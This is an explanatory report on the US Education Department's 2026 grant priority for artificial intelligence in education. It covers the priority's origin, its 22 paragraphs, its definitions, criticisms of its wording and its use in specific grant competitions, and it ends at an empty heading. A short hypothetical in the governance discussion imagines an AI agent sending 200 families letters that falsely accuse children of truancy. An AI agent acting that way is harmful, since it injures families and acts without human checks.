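# The US Education Department's Priority for Artificial Intelligence in Education Grants

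## What a federal grant priority is, and how this one was made

On April 13, 2026, the US Department of Education (the Department) published a seven-page regulation titled "Advancing Artificial Intelligence in Education". The regulation sets out a grant priority, which is a text that the Secretary of Education can attach to a competition for federal money so that the competition requires, favours or invites certain projects. In this case, those are projects that teach about artificial intelligence (AI) or use it in education. The priority took effect on May 13, 2026. The U.S. Department of Education's *Final Priority and Definitions* (2026) (the final notice) contains the priority's wording and the Department's answers to public comments.

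The priority adds no money to any programme and requires nothing of any school. A school district can ignore it unless the district applies for a competitive federal grant and the Secretary has used the priority in that competition. In the *Final Priority and Definitions* (2026) for a sister priority on patriotic education, the Department likewise told commenters that the notice came with no funds and that the Department had no authority to control what schools teach.

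### Competitive money and formula money

The Department gives out grants in two ways. For a formula grant, Congress sets a formula in law that divides the money, based for example on the number of poor children in each district. Discretionary grants are awarded by competition. States, districts, colleges and nonprofit groups submit proposals, reviewers score them, and the Department chooses the winners. The Secretary can attach a priority only to a competition, because formula grants have no competing applications to choose among.

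The word "discretionary" can mislead here, because in budget law it means money that Congress votes each year. In that sense, nearly all of the Department's annual appropriation is discretionary ($79.0 billion for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* (2026)). Most of that money is not awarded by competition. About three-quarters typically goes either to school districts, chiefly for disadvantaged pupils and pupils with disabilities, or to low-income college students as Pell Grants. Title I-A, the programme for schools with many poor pupils, receives $18.4 billion. Special education grants to states received $14.2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *FY 2027 President's Budget*.

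The Department awarded about $6 billion in competitive grants in fiscal 2023, according to *Education Grant Priorities*, a December 2024 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. That equals roughly 8 percent of the 2026 appropriation, though the comparison is inexact because the figures come from different years.

The AI priority can affect only part of the $6 billion. Some competitive money pays for the later years of projects that the Department chose in earlier competitions. The Secretary can also use a supplemental priority only where a programme's governing law permits it, according to *Final Priorities and Definitions* (2025), the Department's Federal Register notice on three earlier priorities. Individual programmes are modest in size. *Federal Education-Related Discretionary Programs*, a fiscal 2026 budget table posted by the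 Iowa teachers' union ISEA, lists $235 million for education innovation and research, $139 million for magnet schools and $90 million for Supporting Effective Educator Development, which pays for teacher training. The Congressional Research Service estimates that all federal sources together supply only about 12 percent of the money that public schools spend.

Competitive grants give an administration room to choose. Education Week (2026) noted that formula money for schools typically starts to reach the states in July, while competitions can open at any time of year. When the Department held back formula money past July 1 in 2025, states and school districts sued. The Department released the money by late July, and Congress then legislated on the timing of the next year's release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Forward-Funded Federal Education Programs*.

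Competitive programmes have had less protection. In *Trump Sidestepped Congress on More Than $1 Billion in Ed. Spending* (2026), the education reporter Mark Lieberman found that every shift of fiscal 2025 money the Department documented affected competitive programmes rather than the formula grants for schools. The money can also stall before a competition ends. Lieberman reported in *Trump Holds Back $2 Billion for Education Grants. What Will Happen Next?* (2026) that on May 5, 2026, eight days before the AI priority took effect, the White House budget office was still withholding more than $2 billion that Congress had approved for over 30 education programmes.

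### One text for every programme

The Department writes some priorities for a single programme and others, called supplemental priorities, for all of them. The Secretary can attach all or part of a supplemental priority to any suitable competition, in existing programmes or ones that Congress creates later. The Department's *Fiscal Year 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026) describes supplemental priorities as tools for bringing grant competitions into line with the administration's aims.

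The Education Department has been setting department-wide grant priorities for a quarter of a century. GAO counted 78 of them in 15 announcements between 2001 and 2021, under presidents of both parties. Each set tends to reflect the concerns of its time. Priorities covered critical-need languages in 2006 and 2008, remote learning in 2020 and the effects of COVID-19 in 2021. Some addressed technology well before AI became a priority. "Using technology to improve instruction" was a theme in 2011 and 2014, and a 2018 priority promoted computer science.

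The Department must normally publish a proposed priority and take comments before it can affect an applicant's chances. A supplemental priority saves time because it goes through that step only once and then stays available until the Department replaces it.

### Absolute, competitive preference and invitational

The same priority can have very different force, depending on how the Secretary uses it. *Annual absolute, competitive preference, and invitational priorities*, section 75.105 of title 34 of the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets out the choices.

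Under an absolute priority, the Secretary reserves all or part of a programme's funds for applications that meet the priority, and the Department considers no others for that money. For example, if the Department opened a teacher-training competition only to projects that prepare teachers to teach about AI, a college with an excellent plan for teaching phonics would be ineligible. Some notices list several absolute priorities and require applicants to meet only one or some of them.

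A competitive preference priority gives applications that meet it an advantage, usually extra points. The Department scores every application on selection criteria, which are questions about the quality of the project, and then adds bonus points according to how well the application meets the priority. The application notice, which opens the competition, must state the maximum bonus. If the notice offers up to 5 points for AI on top of 100 for the criteria, an application that scores 86 on the criteria and earns the full AI bonus totals 91 and ranks above one that scores 90 and does not address AI. The Secretary can also use the preference as a tie-break, choosing an application that meets the priority over one of comparable merit that does not.

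An invitational priority only states the Department's interest in a topic. For example, the Department might write in a magnet-school notice that it would welcome plans for AI courses, but an application with such a plan would receive the same score as it would without one. This is the only type of priority that never requires public comment beforehand, which is reasonable because it doesn't change any applicant's chances.

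The Department has tended to use the stronger forms of priority. GAO examined 165 grant announcements from fiscal 2001 to 2024 in three large school programmes, and all but four contained at least one priority. Absolute priorities were the most common type in the school safety and education innovation programmes, while competitive preference priorities were the most common in the charter school programme. The Department used invitational priorities relatively rarely in all three.

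### From an executive order to a regulation

The AI priority began with Executive Order 14277, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (2025), created a White House task force on AI education that included the Secretary of Education. It gave the Secretary 90 days to issue guidance on using formula and discretionary grants for AI, and to find ways for existing research programmes to help states and districts use AI. The Department issued the guidance in July 2025. The order also gave the Secretary 120 days to "take steps to prioritize the use of AI" in discretionary grants for teacher training.

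That last instruction is the direct source of the priority, but it is narrower than the priority itself. The order named teacher-training programmes under the Elementary and Secondary Education Act and Title II of the Higher Education Act. It listed four purposes: cutting time-consuming administrative work, improving teacher training and evaluation, helping teachers of all subjects to bring in the basics of AI, and preparing teachers to teach computer science and AI as subjects. The Department wrote a priority for any discretionary grant programme it runs and added many other uses, some of them in phrases from elsewhere in the order. Another section of the order gave some support for this wider scope. It directed the agencies on the task force to look for federal funds, including discretionary grants, that could pay for AI education in schools, and to give such uses priority where practicable.

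The U.S. Department of Education published its *Proposed Priority and Definitions* (2025) (the proposal) on July 21, 2025, a month ahead of the 120-day deadline. The public had 30 days, until August 20, to comment through a government website, and over 300 parties did. That was fewer than the more than 1,500 who had commented on the Department's first three priorities that year, or the more than 5,000 who later commented on patriotic education.

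The final notice came nearly eight months after the comment period ended, and the government was shut down for part of that time, from October 1 to November 12. The Department's January 2026 financial report already listed AI among the priorities that guide its grantmaking, although the text was still only a proposal.

In the final notice the Department sorted the comments by subject, answered each group and recorded any change. It accepted several additions, for instance that AI teaching in schools should be age-appropriate. It refused requests for binding federal rules on matters such as parental consent and the vetting of suppliers, on the ground that states and localities are better placed to decide them. The main steps ran as follows:

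| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 23, 2025 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14277 |
| July 21, 2025 | The Department publishes the proposal |
| August 20, 2025 | The comment period closes |
| April 13, 2026 | The Department publishes the final notice |
| May 13, 2026 | The priority takes effect |

### The reasons the Department gave

In the background to the proposal, the Department started with AI literacy, which it described as the knowledge, skills and attitudes people need to thrive in a world influenced by AI. It argued that pupils need AI literacy to take part as AI spreads into decision-making, communication and careers. It wanted them to move "from passive users of AI to active creators and innovators", and thought that to do so they must also understand some computer science, such as algorithms and data analysis.

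The Department also said that AI tools, "when used effectively", could help teachers fit lessons to individual pupils, spot gaps in their learning and improve results. In words taken almost unchanged from the executive order, it said that early exposure to AI would develop "an AI-ready workforce and the next generation of American AI innovators". By the final notice, it was putting American leadership first, arguing that young people had to learn to use AI effectively for the country to remain "a global leader in this advanced technology".

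Much of this is a judgment about what schools are for, which no experiment could settle. Experiments could test whether AI tools improve learning, but the Department cited no study on that question in its background section. It told GAO in 2024 that it develops priorities from evidence, from ideas in the field, or in response to national circumstances. The AI priority seems to be mostly a response to national circumstances.

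Some commenters urged the Department to keep AI away from children, calling its use in education unstudied and unregulated. Others wanted pupils to master basic academic skills first, or feared harm to critical thinking and emotional development. The Department replied that it "is not directly providing students with AI technology" by finalising the priority, and that families and educators could weigh the benefits against the risks. This is legally correct but doesn't really answer the objection, because attaching the priority to a competition is meant to produce more AI projects, and some of those will give pupils AI tools.

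The Department's cost estimate is similarly weak. It estimated "no or minimal costs", since applying is voluntary and grant funds pay for the work, and it predicted that the priority would bring in better applications. It based its claim that applicants would spend no more effort than before on its administrative experience and gave no figures. Applicants who want the bonus points still have to design an AI component and write it up, and those who leave it out may lose to someone who included one.

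### The other priorities of 2025 and 2026

The AI priority is one of seven supplemental priorities that Secretary of Education Linda McMahon issued between September 2025 and May 2026. The first three cleared the ground for the rest: they replaced the Biden administration's set of December 2021 and every other department-wide supplemental priority from before January 20, 2025. The AI priority's six companions, with the dates of their final versions, are:

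- Evidence-based literacy (September 9, 2025), on proven methods of teaching reading
- Educational choice (September 9, 2025), on wider access to alternatives such as charter schools
- Returning education to the states (September 9, 2025), which lets the Department favour state applicants
- Meaningful learning opportunities (February 12, 2026), on mathematics, tutoring, teaching materials and new kinds of assessment
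- Career pathways and workforce readiness (April 13, 2026), on skilled trades, work-based learning and industry credentials
- Patriotic education (May 22, 2026), on American history and the country's founding principles

Some of these are in tension with each other. The administration wants to close the Department and hand its functions to the states, and commenters on the patriotic education priority asked how that aim fits with federal rewards for a particular kind of teaching. The Department answered that a priority does not mandate a curriculum and leaves standards to states, districts and parents. The same question and answer apply to AI. Both aims can appear in a single competition because the Secretary may attach several priorities at once, and GAO found announcements with as many as ten.

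## What the priority lets grants pay for, paragraph by paragraph

The priority consists of two lists of activities, each with eleven numbered paragraphs. Part (a) covers projects that teach people about AI, and part (b) covers projects that use AI to teach, advise or run a school. The Department introduced both lists with "one or more of the following", so a project that matches any one of the 22 paragraphs meets the full priority. If the Secretary attaches only some of the paragraphs to a competition, an applicant has to match one of those.

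The money must still serve the purpose Congress set for the programme. For example, part (b) includes software for office work, but a college can't spend a teacher-training grant on its admissions office.

### Part (a): teaching about AI

Three paragraphs concern what school and college students learn. Paragraph (a)(i) covers adding AI literacy to ordinary lessons and mentions one skill, detecting AI-generated false information online. Paragraph (a)(ii) covers expanding AI and computer science teaching in schools, and (a)(iii) covers expanding it in a college's general education or core curriculum, which students take whatever their major. A middle school could use (a)(i) for a history unit in which 13-year-olds trace photographs to their sources and work out which ones came from an image generator, without needing to use an AI tool themselves.

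Four paragraphs pay for training teachers:

- (a)(iv) puts AI and computer science into the courses that colleges run for future and working teachers.
- (a)(v) helps teachers of any subject to bring in the basics of AI.
- (a)(vi) prepares teachers to teach AI in computer science and similar courses, and includes instruction on using AI responsibly.
- (a)(xi) trains educators in age-appropriate ways of teaching about AI.

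A summer institute where 60 biology and civics teachers each rework one unit to include AI would match (a)(v). If the institute prepared the same teachers to teach a year-long AI elective, it would match (a)(vi) instead. The difference matters only if the Secretary picks only one of those two paragraphs.

Paragraphs (a)(vii) and (a)(viii) cover credentials. The first supports dual enrolment, in which high school pupils take courses that also count towards a college qualification. For example, a community college and three districts could offer an introduction to machine learning that earns pupils three college credits. The wording suits a college or nonprofit group, because the applicant is supposed to "partner with" state or local education agencies. A school district working alone is closer to (a)(viii), which supports AI courses and certification programmes for high school pupils. Both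 ideas come from the apprenticeship section of the executive order in the Federal Register. That section gave most of the work to the Secretary of Labor.

The remaining two paragraphs let grants pay for spreading "appropriate methods" of integrating AI into education (a)(ix) and for building evidence about them (a)(x). Commenters had asked for money for pilots. One wanted states to pilot AI-driven accommodations on standardised tests, based on pupils' needs rather than a diagnosis. The Department answered that (a)(x) could already cover pilots and demonstration projects. A university could therefore propose, for example, to compare two ways of teaching AI in 40 schools.

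### Part (b): using AI

Four paragraphs cover tutoring and other help for learners. Paragraph (b)(i) is for gifted pupils and others who need advanced work, and (b)(ii) is for those who are behind or at risk of not graduating. Paragraph (b)(iv) covers AI tools that adapt lessons to individual pupils, and its examples include adaptive software, virtual teaching assistants and data analysis. Paragraph (b)(ix) covers teaching resources, "high-impact tutoring" and advice on college and careers. A district might offer three half-hour sessions a week with an AI tutor to pupils who failed algebra, while a human tutor reads the transcripts and steps in when someone gets stuck. That project would match (b)(ii) and (b)(iv), and arguably (b)(ix). None of these paragraphs requires the applicant to have research showing that the tool works.

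Paragraph (b)(iii) covers teaching and services for pupils with disabilities, from early intervention for babies and toddlers through college. A speech therapist with a large rural caseload could use AI to draft practice exercises for a two-year-old's parents, then check and correct the drafts. Paragraph (b)(x) supports universal design for learning, which means planning teaching from the start so that pupils of differing abilities can take it in and show what they know. A grant could pay a science department to build units that offer each lesson as text, audio and captioned video, with AI producing the alternative versions and teachers reviewing them.

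The priority's next three paragraphs mainly cover AI used by teachers. Paragraph (b)(v) supports grantees that use AI in teaching, tutoring or teacher training, (b)(vi) supports its use in teacher-preparation programmes, and (b)(vii) covers AI that improves "teacher training and evaluation". A college could record student teachers' practice lessons and have software count how often each one asks an open question, so that a coach can go through the results with them. A district could use the same software to help rate its employed teachers, where the stakes are much higher, and (b)(vii) does not distinguish between these uses.

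Paragraph (b)(viii) covers AI that cuts "time-intensive administrative tasks" in classrooms and schools. A school could use a grant for AI that draws up bus timetables or drafts routine letters home.

The last paragraph, (b)(xi), reads in full: "The use of AI technology to improve program outcomes." It is far broader than the other ten, since almost any applicant who uses AI can say that it will improve the programme's results. The Department added it after commenters praised AI's potential to save time and improve results. It said it wanted to recognise the potential for "building evidence" of such gains, but the paragraph does not require applicants to produce any evidence. When a competition includes (b)(xi), the more specific paragraphs of part (b) do little to limit which applicants can meet the priority.

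### What changed between the proposal and the final notice

The U.S. Department of Education kept most of its July 2025 wording. The table lists every substantive change and whether the Department announced it in its answers to comments.

| Where | Proposal | Final notice | Announced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(ii) | AI and computer science education in schools | Adds "age-appropriate" | Yes |
| (a)(vii) | Postsecondary credentials and industry credentials | Postsecondary credit or industry credentials | No |
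| (a)(xi) | Absent | Training in age-appropriate methods | Yes |
| (b), opening words | "Appropriate use" | "Appropriate and ethical use" | Yes |
| (b)(iii) | Instruction or services for people with disabilities | Adds "including early intervention, special education and related services" | No |
| (b)(v) | "Resources and support" | "Resources and support to grantees" | No |
| (b)(x) | Absent | Universal design for learning | Yes |
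| (b)(xi) | Absent | AI to improve programme outcomes | Yes |
| Definition of AI | Reference to a statute | Same reference, with a sentence of the statute in a footnote | Yes |
| Definition of AI literacy | Knowledge, skills and attitudes | Adds ethical reasoning, critical social inquiry, interdisciplinary problem-solving and creativity | Yes |
| Definition of AI literacy | No mention of civic awareness | Adds "civic awareness" | No |

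The Department said that it generally does not discuss "technical and other minor changes", which may be why it did not discuss some of these. The change to (a)(vii) is a sensible correction because the final version fits what dual enrolment normally offers. A pupil who passes one college course earns credit but rarely a credential, and the draft apparently required a course to lead to both college and industry credentials.

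The two words the Department added to (b)(v) are harder to explain. Under the draft, a university could have offered AI training to tutors in any twelve districts. Read literally, the final version covers that work only if the districts are grantees. The Department may have been thinking of commenters who asked for technical assistance (expert help for schools carrying out projects), but it recorded no change in response to them. The loss is small because a tutoring project can still use (b)(iv) or (b)(ix).

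Some commenters got less than they asked for in the announced changes. One suggested supporting age-appropriate methods of AI education in general, and the Department turned this into the new paragraph (a)(xi), which is about training educators. It is also the only paragraph that mentions pupils' safety, as something for teachers to consider when they choose AI tools. A project under any other paragraph can meet the priority without addressing safety.

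The Department handled accessibility in a similar way. Commenters wanted it to require that AI projects work for poorer communities, pupils with disabilities and pupils who speak other languages at home. The Department agreed that accessibility was important and added (b)(x), but only as one option among eleven. Its answer to the commenters cited "universal design", which means making products that people with the widest possible range of abilities can use, but the priority refers instead to "universal design for learning", which means flexible teaching. An applicant can plan flexible lessons around software that a blind pupil can't use. Disability law still applies to that applicant, as the Department pointed out, but (b)(x) doesn't by itself ensure that the software is accessible.

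The Department added the words "and ethical" after commenters had asked for much more. One wanted mandatory tests for bias in the AI models that schools use. Another wanted grantees to document an AI system's data sources, limits and biases when the system affects high-stakes decisions such as grading, placement or evaluation. The Department replied that existing law, grant rules and its July 2025 guidance already covered many of these concerns, and that extra documentation rules would duplicate them. It did not define "ethical", so reviewers will have to decide what the word means.

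In the same answer, the Department agreed with commenters that AI projects should not be judged "solely by efficiency or automation metrics", but also by progress in learning and readiness for the future. Yet it did not change (b)(viii), so a project that only saves office staff time still meets the priority.

### What counts as artificial intelligence

The Department defined AI by pointing to a federal statute from 2020. The Council for Exceptional Children's *ED Adopts Definition for AI and Identifies Grant Priority* (2026) noted that this replaced the Department's plainer descriptions of tools that simulate human intelligence or automate tasks such as grading. The council represents special education professionals. Several commenters found a bare legal reference unclear. The Department kept the reference because other federal documents use it, including three of President Trump's executive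 orders. It quoted the statute's first sentence in a footnote.

Under that sentence, AI is a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that humans set. The footnote leaves out the statute's second sentence, under which AI systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to work out options for information or action (U.S. Code, 2024). Both sentences apply because the Department adopted the statute's meaning, not just the part it quoted.

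A chatbot clearly qualifies, and so does a lot of software that schools bought long before chatbots. For example, some maths programs estimate from a pupil's answers which skills the pupil has mastered, then choose the next problem. Such a program works toward a goal that people set, builds a model of the pupil and uses the model to make a decision. A district that doesn't want children talking to chatbots could still meet the priority with a program like this.

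Simpler software is harder to classify. Some programs send every pupil who misses three questions to the same review lesson. This counts as a decision under the first sentence, but the program applies a fixed rule and forms no model, so it fits the second sentence badly. An electronic gradebook that averages marks falls outside altogether because it only does arithmetic.

### AI literacy and computer science

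The final definition says AI literacy consists of "technical knowledge, durable skills, civic awareness and future ready attitudes". Learners who have it can use AI, make things with it, "manage" it and "design" it, and they can judge critically what good or harm it may do and what it implies. Almost all of this matches a definition in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2025), a draft framework for schools from the European Commission and the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The draft came out two months before the Department's proposal. The Department did not credit the framework, and its one cut was the word "ethical" from "ethical implications". After commenters asked for more ethics in the definition, the Department added "ethical reasoning". According to the European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*, the finished framework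 of June 2026 replaces "design" with "shape" and still mentions ethical implications.

"Civic awareness" does not appear in the European definition. One commenter had argued that people who could operate AI tools but lacked civic awareness and ethical reasoning would not support a strong American role in AI. The Department probably took the phrase from that comment, although its list of changes omits the phrase. The Department rejected other additions, saying they would make the definition cumbersome and too prescriptive. It cited an executive order that told federal officials to give AI vendors latitude, but that order has little to do with what pupils should learn.

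The definition of computer science, the most precise of the three, covers the study of computers and algorithms, including coding, hardware, data analysis, machine learning and AI. It excludes everyday computer use, such as browsing the internet or working with word processors, spreadsheets and presentation software. A course qualifies if it focuses on "creating and developing technology, not just utilizing it". One commenter pointed out that pupils need everyday computer skills before they can open AI learning materials, and suggested adding digital or media literacy. The Department left the definition unchanged because it thought the additions would not meaningfully expand it.

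The distinction between using and creating technology has limited importance here, because AI literacy includes both. A lesson on writing better instructions for a chatbot is not computer science, but it can teach AI literacy and so match (a)(i). If a beginners' course in the programming language Python never mentions AI, a reviewer could reasonably say that it doesn't meet the priority. The course is certainly computer science, but (a)(ii) refers to "AI and computer science education", under a heading about understanding AI.

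### What the Department chose not to define

The Department did not define "age-appropriate," which appears in (a)(ii) and (a)(xi). Commenters had asked for clear policies for each grade and for national standards on teaching AI literacy to children. The Department replied that families and the people closest to the students can best decide what is age-appropriate, which fits the administration's wish to return education to the states. Without a definition, two applicants can propose the same lesson for children four years apart in age and both call it age-appropriate.

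The word is missing from part (b), where children are most likely to use AI themselves. Part (b) requires only that the use be "appropriate and ethical". The Department did not tell reviewers to consider a child's age when they decide what is appropriate, though they may well do so.

Commenters proposed at least 19 more definitions, including "generative AI", "high impact tutoring", "prompting" and "responsible ethical safe AI use". The Department declined to add any of them, partly because education law already uses many of the terms and partly because more definitions would limit how it could use the priority. It suggested that it could explain its intentions for a particular competition in a non-binding note or an invitational priority. Applicants may therefore need to check the application notice as well as the priority to learn what a term means.

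### Three criticisms of the wording

The most detailed critique of the text is John Bailey's *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority* (2026), which the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published two weeks after the final notice. Bailey called the priority thoughtful and praised it for treating AI as a means rather than an end, but he also found problems with its terms, an omission and the way it describes the technology.

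Bailey complains that "durable skills", "future-ready attitudes" and "civic awareness" have no settled meaning. The draft framework from the European Commission and OECD offers a partial answer for the first two. It lists seven skills, including critical thinking, communication and breaking a problem into parts that an AI system can help with, and five attitudes: responsible, curious, innovative, adaptable and empathetic. An applicant could borrow these lists, but the Department didn't adopt them, and a reviewer might have something else in mind. In February 2026, the Labor Department published its own AI literacy framework with five different content areas, according to *E-Update for February 23, 2026* (2026) from EducationCounsel, an education policy consultancy. So Bailey is right that there is no consensus, even within the federal government. His complaint is strongest for "civic awareness",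 which the Department neither defined nor explained.

Paragraph (b)(ix) refers to "high-quality instructional resources", a phrase from the executive order. Bailey found it surprising that the AI priority never mentions "high-quality instructional materials", the term the Department's priority on meaningful learning opportunities relies on. In its September 2025 proposal for the learning priority, the Department defined such materials as standards-aligned and rich in content, with a coherent sequence for each grade, lesson plans, built-in assessments and support for teachers. EducationCounsel reported that the final version differed only slightly.

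Because of this omission, a tool that writes a single worksheet on request could count as an instructional resource under the AI priority, though it falls far short of the definition of high-quality materials. The mismatch arose partly because the Department proposed the AI priority two months before the learning priority. But it had another two months after finalising the learning priority to bring the texts into line.

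There is a similar gap for tutoring, and it may matter more. The learning priority, as the Department proposed it, also covers high-impact tutoring and lists AI as one way to deliver it. It requires the tutoring to take place during the regular school day and follow practices with strong, moderate or promising evidence, which are the federal grades of research support. Paragraph (b)(ix) of the AI priority also uses the phrase "high-impact tutoring" but sets neither condition. The Secretary can make up for this by attaching both priorities to a competition or by writing an evidence requirement into the application notice.

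The priority covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own for hours and make decisions along the way. Bailey's last criticism, that the document suits "ChatGPT-4 chatbots and classroom tools" and not agents, is mistaken as a claim about coverage. The statutory definition includes systems that make decisions, and its second sentence refers to "action". An agent that reads absence records, writes to parents and books meetings would be AI under the statute, and its work would match (b)(viii). The definition of AI literacy also includes the ability to "manage" AI. In the European framework that means choosing which tasks to delegate and checking the results, and the draft names autonomous agents as a type of AI system.

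Bailey's argument about governance is better. The Department mostly listed tutors, assistants and analytics tools, and it set no conditions specifically for systems that act without waiting for a person. If the agent in the example sent 200 families letters containing a false accusation of truancy, the priority would not help determine who should have checked the letters first. Applicants have to settle that in their own plans, and reviewers can only ask whether the use is "appropriate and ethical".

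### Three invented projects

Imagine a competition to which the Secretary has attached the entire priority.

A community college in a farming region asks for money to train 20 high school teachers to teach an introductory AI course, including how to use AI responsibly. Four nearby districts will offer the course for dual enrolment, and pupils who pass will earn three college credits. The project clearly fits the priority, because the training matches (a)(vi) and the credits match (a)(vii) without a generous reading of any term. But it would not meet the priority in a competition that used only part (b), because nobody in the project uses AI to teach or to run anything.

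A school district wants to renew its licence for reading software it bought in 2016. The software sends every pupil who scores below 70 percent on a quiz to the same review lesson. Pupils who are behind in reading are the group that (b)(ii) describes, but the project is borderline for two reasons. Such fixed rules may not be AI under the second sentence of the statute. Part (b) is also for projects that "expand" the use of AI, and a renewal only continues what the district already does. The application would be much stronger if the district moved to software that estimates each pupil's skills from their answers, and added schools that don't yet have such a program.

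Another district proposes to buy laptops and teach nine-year-olds to type, use a word processor and browse the web safely. This falls outside the priority because the definition of computer science excludes these skills by name and the plan involves no AI, even if the lessons might be useful preparation for it. The district could add a unit in which pupils check an AI-written summary against the original article for mistakes. That unit would match (a)(i), but a reviewer who awards points based on how well an application meets the priority would have little reason to give many for one unit in a typing course.

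## How the Department attaches the priority to a grant competition

The AI priority affects applications only when officials include it in a particular competition. They choose a programme whose law allows AI projects, decide whether to use all or part of the priority, select one of the three priority types, set any points for meeting it, and publish an application notice. In April and May 2026, the Department included the priority in at least four competitions. It left the priority out of at least seven others that it opened after publishing the final notice.

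### Picking a programme

An official has to start with the programme's own law and rules, which still limit what the money can pay for. The Strengthening Institutions Program, for example, helps colleges that have many low-income students and spend little per student. Its application notice, the U.S. Department of Education's *Strengthening Institutions Program* (2026), offers points for AI but also lists costs that the grant can't cover, such as student recruitment and most services to high school pupils. A college could use the grant to add an AI course to its core curriculum, but not to run a chatbot that recruits students.

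Officials didn't fully reconcile the AI priority with these rules. They included the paragraph on dual enrolment, although dual-enrolment pupils are still in high school. For a different bonus, on short job-training programmes, they added a note explaining how to comply with the grant programme's ban on most non-credit courses. They added no such note for dual enrolment, so a college that wants AI points for it would be wise to ask first which costs it can charge to the grant.

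The Department may choose a different focus even where the law allows AI projects. The U.S. Department of Education's *State Personnel Development Grants (SPDG)* (2026) is the notice for grants that help states train people who work with disabled children. The law allows these grants to fund training teachers to use technology, so AI would have fit. The Department instead considered only applications that expand Registered Apprenticeships, which are paid training jobs approved by the Labor Department or a state agency.

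### Picking paragraphs

Using the whole priority gives applicants the most freedom, and officials don't have to guess which kind of AI project will turn out best. But reviewers would have to compare, say, a high school elective on machine learning with software that draws up bus timetables. They would also have to accept almost any use of AI under the catch-all paragraph (b)(xi). Using a single paragraph makes applications easier to compare and keeps them close to the programme's purpose, but excludes good projects that fall just outside it.

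The U.S. Department of Education used only paragraph (a)(v) in its main teacher-training competition, *Supporting Effective Educator Development (SEED)* (2026). That paragraph covers helping teachers bring the basics of AI into their own subjects. A college can earn AI points for training biology teachers to explain how image-recognition software classifies cells. Preparing teachers to teach a separate AI course doesn't qualify, because it falls under paragraph (a)(vi), and neither does using AI to coach teachers without teaching them about it.

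The Strengthening Institutions notice is much broader and includes 12 of the 22 paragraphs. Officials left out several that apply only to schools, such as the one on AI courses for high school pupils, but also some that would suit a college, including the one on students with disabilities.

Officials can also cut words from a paragraph. The U.S. Department of Education's *Fund for the Improvement of Postsecondary Education* (2026) includes a competition for projects that help college students stay enrolled and graduate. For this competition, the Department used paragraph (b)(ii), on learners who are behind, but removed its reference to schools. It then added paragraph (b)(xi) as an alternative, which undid most of the narrowing.

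### Picking a type

If an official makes AI the only absolute priority, every winner will have an AI project, but the pool of applicants will shrink. Suppose 40 colleges would normally apply and only eight have a credible plan for AI. The Department would have to choose among those eight and any others that added AI just to qualify, so it might fund weaker projects than it otherwise would.

The student success competition avoids this problem by using an absolute priority that requires each applicant to address one of four subjects: AI, credentials and work-based learning, short job-training programmes, or support for moving from college to a career. This keeps the competition open to a wide range of projects, but the Department could make all nine expected awards without choosing an AI project. It planned to divide the $45 million equally between early projects and those with stronger evidence,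 not among the four subjects.

Officials could set aside part of a competition's money for AI, which would guarantee some AI projects without excluding everyone else. The U.S. Department of Education's *Jacob K. Javits Gifted and Talented Students Education Program* (2026) divided a competition this way by type of applicant. State and tribal education agencies were in one funding category and all other applicants in another, and the Department said it intended to make awards in both if the applications were good enough. None of the four AI competitions has a separate category for AI.

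A competitive preference priority gives AI proposals a bonus but still lets other applicants compete. The Department used it in three of the four competitions, and it is probably the best choice when officials don't know how many good AI proposals to expect. Its weakness is that the outcome is hard to predict, because the bonus may decide several awards or none.

An invitational priority suits a programme where AI might be useful but officials don't want to distort the scoring. The Department issued no invitational AI priority in the competitions surveyed below, though it came close in *Historically Black Colleges and Universities (HBCU) and Tribally Controlled Colleges and Universities* (2026), a notice on research facilities. In the overview, it encouraged projects that support American leadership in AI, but the formal invitational priority is about linking research with workforce development.

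### Setting the points

Officials must decide whether a bonus is all-or-nothing or can be awarded in part. In the 2026 notices, all-or-nothing bonuses mostly reward facts that staff can check, such as a governor's endorsement or a rural campus. The AI bonus is always worth "up to" a maximum, so reviewers must judge how well each project meets the priority. They can give little credit to a token AI workshop, but two reviewers may score the same plan differently.

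The value of the AI bonus depends on the other bonuses on offer. In the teacher-training competition, an applicant can earn both up to 5 points for AI and 10 points for the endorsement of a governor or state education chief. In the Strengthening Institutions competition, an applicant may choose only one of three themes: AI, job credentials or short training programmes. Each is worth up to 5 points. Choosing AI therefore gives a college an advantage over rivals that choose no theme, but not over a rival with an equally good plan for job credentials.

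The largest AI bonus, up to 10 points, is in a small competition for free college textbooks, also under the U.S. Department of Education's *Fund for the Improvement of Postsecondary Education* (2026). The only other bonus, also worth 10 points, is reserved for state higher education agencies, so an ordinary college can earn extra points only by including AI. The Department expects to make just four awards, so a college that leaves AI out takes a considerable risk.

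### Writing and publishing the notice

In the final notice, the U.S. Department of Education said it would decide for each competition whether to require evidence. In the student success competition, every applicant must cite one or two studies. Early projects need research suggesting that a key part of the plan is likely to work, while larger projects need moderate evidence. Winners must also pay for an independent evaluation. A college that wants to use an AI tutor for remedial algebra must therefore meet an evidence standard that isn't in the AI priority.

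The textbook competition's rules also require all digital content to meet a recognised technical standard for use by people with disabilities, a requirement the AI priority does not include.

The Department now publishes the notice in two parts. For the teacher-training competition, the Department of Education's *Notice Announcing Supporting Effective Educator Development Program Competition* (2026) is a short Federal Register announcement that names AI as a competitive preference priority. The paragraph of the priority that applies and the points it is worth appear only in a longer document on Grants.gov, the federal application website, and that document governs the competition. An applicant who read only the Federal Register announcement could easily prepare the wrong kind of AI project.

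Applicants must also state clearly that they are addressing the AI priority. In the teacher-training and textbook competitions, the Department won't consider or award bonus points for a priority that an applicant fails to identify, however much the project involves AI.

The Department also chooses the deadline, which affects who can use the priority. Teacher-training applicants had 46 days, but colleges in the other three AI competitions had 32 or 33. Registering in the government's database of grant applicants can take several weeks. A college that already had an AI project in mind could meet the shorter deadline, but one that first learned of the bonus from the notice had about a month to design a project, find partners and write the application.

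### Using a priority before it took effect

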